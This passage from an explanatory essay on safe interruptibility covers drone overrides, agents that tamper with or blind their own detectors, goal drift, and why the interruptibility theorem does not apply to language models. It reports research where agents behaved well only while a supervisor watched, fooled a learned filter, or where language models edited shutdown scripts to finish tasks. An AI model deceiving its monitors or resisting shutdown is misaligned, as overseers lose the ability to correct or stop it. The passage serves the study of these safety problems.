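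Handing control back can also be dangerous. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose neural networks keep a running memory of the flight. While a pilot or safety system overrides the network, the memory continues to update along a route the network didn't choose. The interruptions left less usable information in the memory and raised the risk of a collision after the network regained control. Networks designed to account for interruptions did better, and the best of three designs had 74% fewer such collisions than the standard one. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning uses a table of values, which has no running memory that an interruption could disturb.

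*Human Control* (2023) presents an algorithm for keeping agents open to shutdown. The algorithm requires the agent to understand caution and human vigilance as well as shutdown. Obedience can be defined without reference to a person's values, but the definitions of caution and vigilance depend on what the person really wants. In an attentional interrupt, the detector replaces the human observer, so it has to provide the vigilance.

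### Agents that can influence their own detectors

Unlike a person with a remote control, who is usually out of the robot's reach, a robot's own detector may be part of the system that is learning. Langlois and Everitt tested a case in which the agent's behaviour affects whether it gets caught. A supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulation and stops the real agent if the simulated one exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning produced agents that tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught them. Langlois and Everitt consider that arguably preferable, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty. They also cite work by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter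 on its actions.

A safely interruptible agent has no incentive to do this to avoid being stopped, but it has no incentive to keep the detector working either. Suppose a delivery robot can turn its camera towards the road, where the detector would see a child, or towards the house numbers, which helps it find addresses sooner. If its reward covers only deliveries, it will look at the house numbers, though not in order to escape the alarm. Its estimates of future reward leave out interruptions, so losing the detector doesn't lower them, just as drinking the whisky doesn't.

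Designers therefore need more than indifference. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for an agent that accepts correction. Two of them are that the agent tolerates or assists attempts to turn it off, and that it tends to repair broken safety measures. Safe interruptibility only partly addresses the first of these and doesn't address the second.

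Herd, Read and colleagues examine how learning can change what an agent pursues in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. Several of their arguments apply to detectors. In their account, an agent that judges plans by the total reward it will receive may rewire its own motivation if that would bring it endless reward, whereas an agent that judges plans by its present goals would refuse, because those goals would go unmet. A robot of the second kind would protect its pedestrian detector only if pedestrians' safety were among its goals. If it cared only about parcels, its present goals would favour switching the detector off.

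They also describe representation drift, in which the agent's goals stay fixed while its understanding of the world changes. A person might decide that cows count as pets. A robot could start classing people on mobility scooters as vehicles, and a detector that used the same categories would stop recognising them as people. Freezing the detector would prevent this, but then it couldn't learn to recognise a new kind of scooter. Herd and colleagues find a similar trade-off with goals, where a remedy for one kind of change tends to make another worse.

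Their last case is an agent that chooses its environment, or directs its attention and learning, so that its goals seem fulfilled when they aren't. A robot that loses reward whenever its detector reports a near miss could do this by pointing its camera elsewhere, and Waser's machine might do the same. Safe interruptibility doesn't prevent this, because the incentive comes from the penalty, not from being interrupted. Developers who combine a learned fear penalty with an interrupt would have to make sure the robot can't reduce the penalty by seeing less.

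As with Eurisko, the most direct solution is to take the safeguard out of the agent's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. For the delivery robot, this could mean a second camera fixed to the front, running software that the planner can't change. The robot could still choose a dark street where neither camera sees well, so the designers would also need to restrict where it goes or make it slow down in the dark.

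### Why the theorem does not cover language models

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that several leading language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. However, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that clearer instructions eliminated this behavior in three models. Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

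Neither kind of behaviour confirms or contradicts the theorem, because language models don't meet its assumptions. The proof for Q-learning assumes a table with an entry for every action in every state, and infinitely many visits to each entry. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, so it will never receive most of them. It also uses a neural network instead of a table, so training on one text changes its response to others.

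Developers also train language models differently. A model first learns to predict text, which may include many accounts of machines and people avoiding shutdown. Developers then usually adjust its policy directly with reinforcement learning. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues state that policy gradient, a common method of this type, is not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

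Even a model trained with a suitable algorithm could fail the shutdown tests. The theorem concerns what an agent learns from repeated interruptions that replace its actions. In these tests, the model reads that a shutdown is coming and can edit the shutdown script before it runs. Its weights usually stay fixed, so it isn't learning from the interruption. The software that runs the model could still cut it off, as with the interrupted agents that lost their pending tool calls, provided the model can't change that software.
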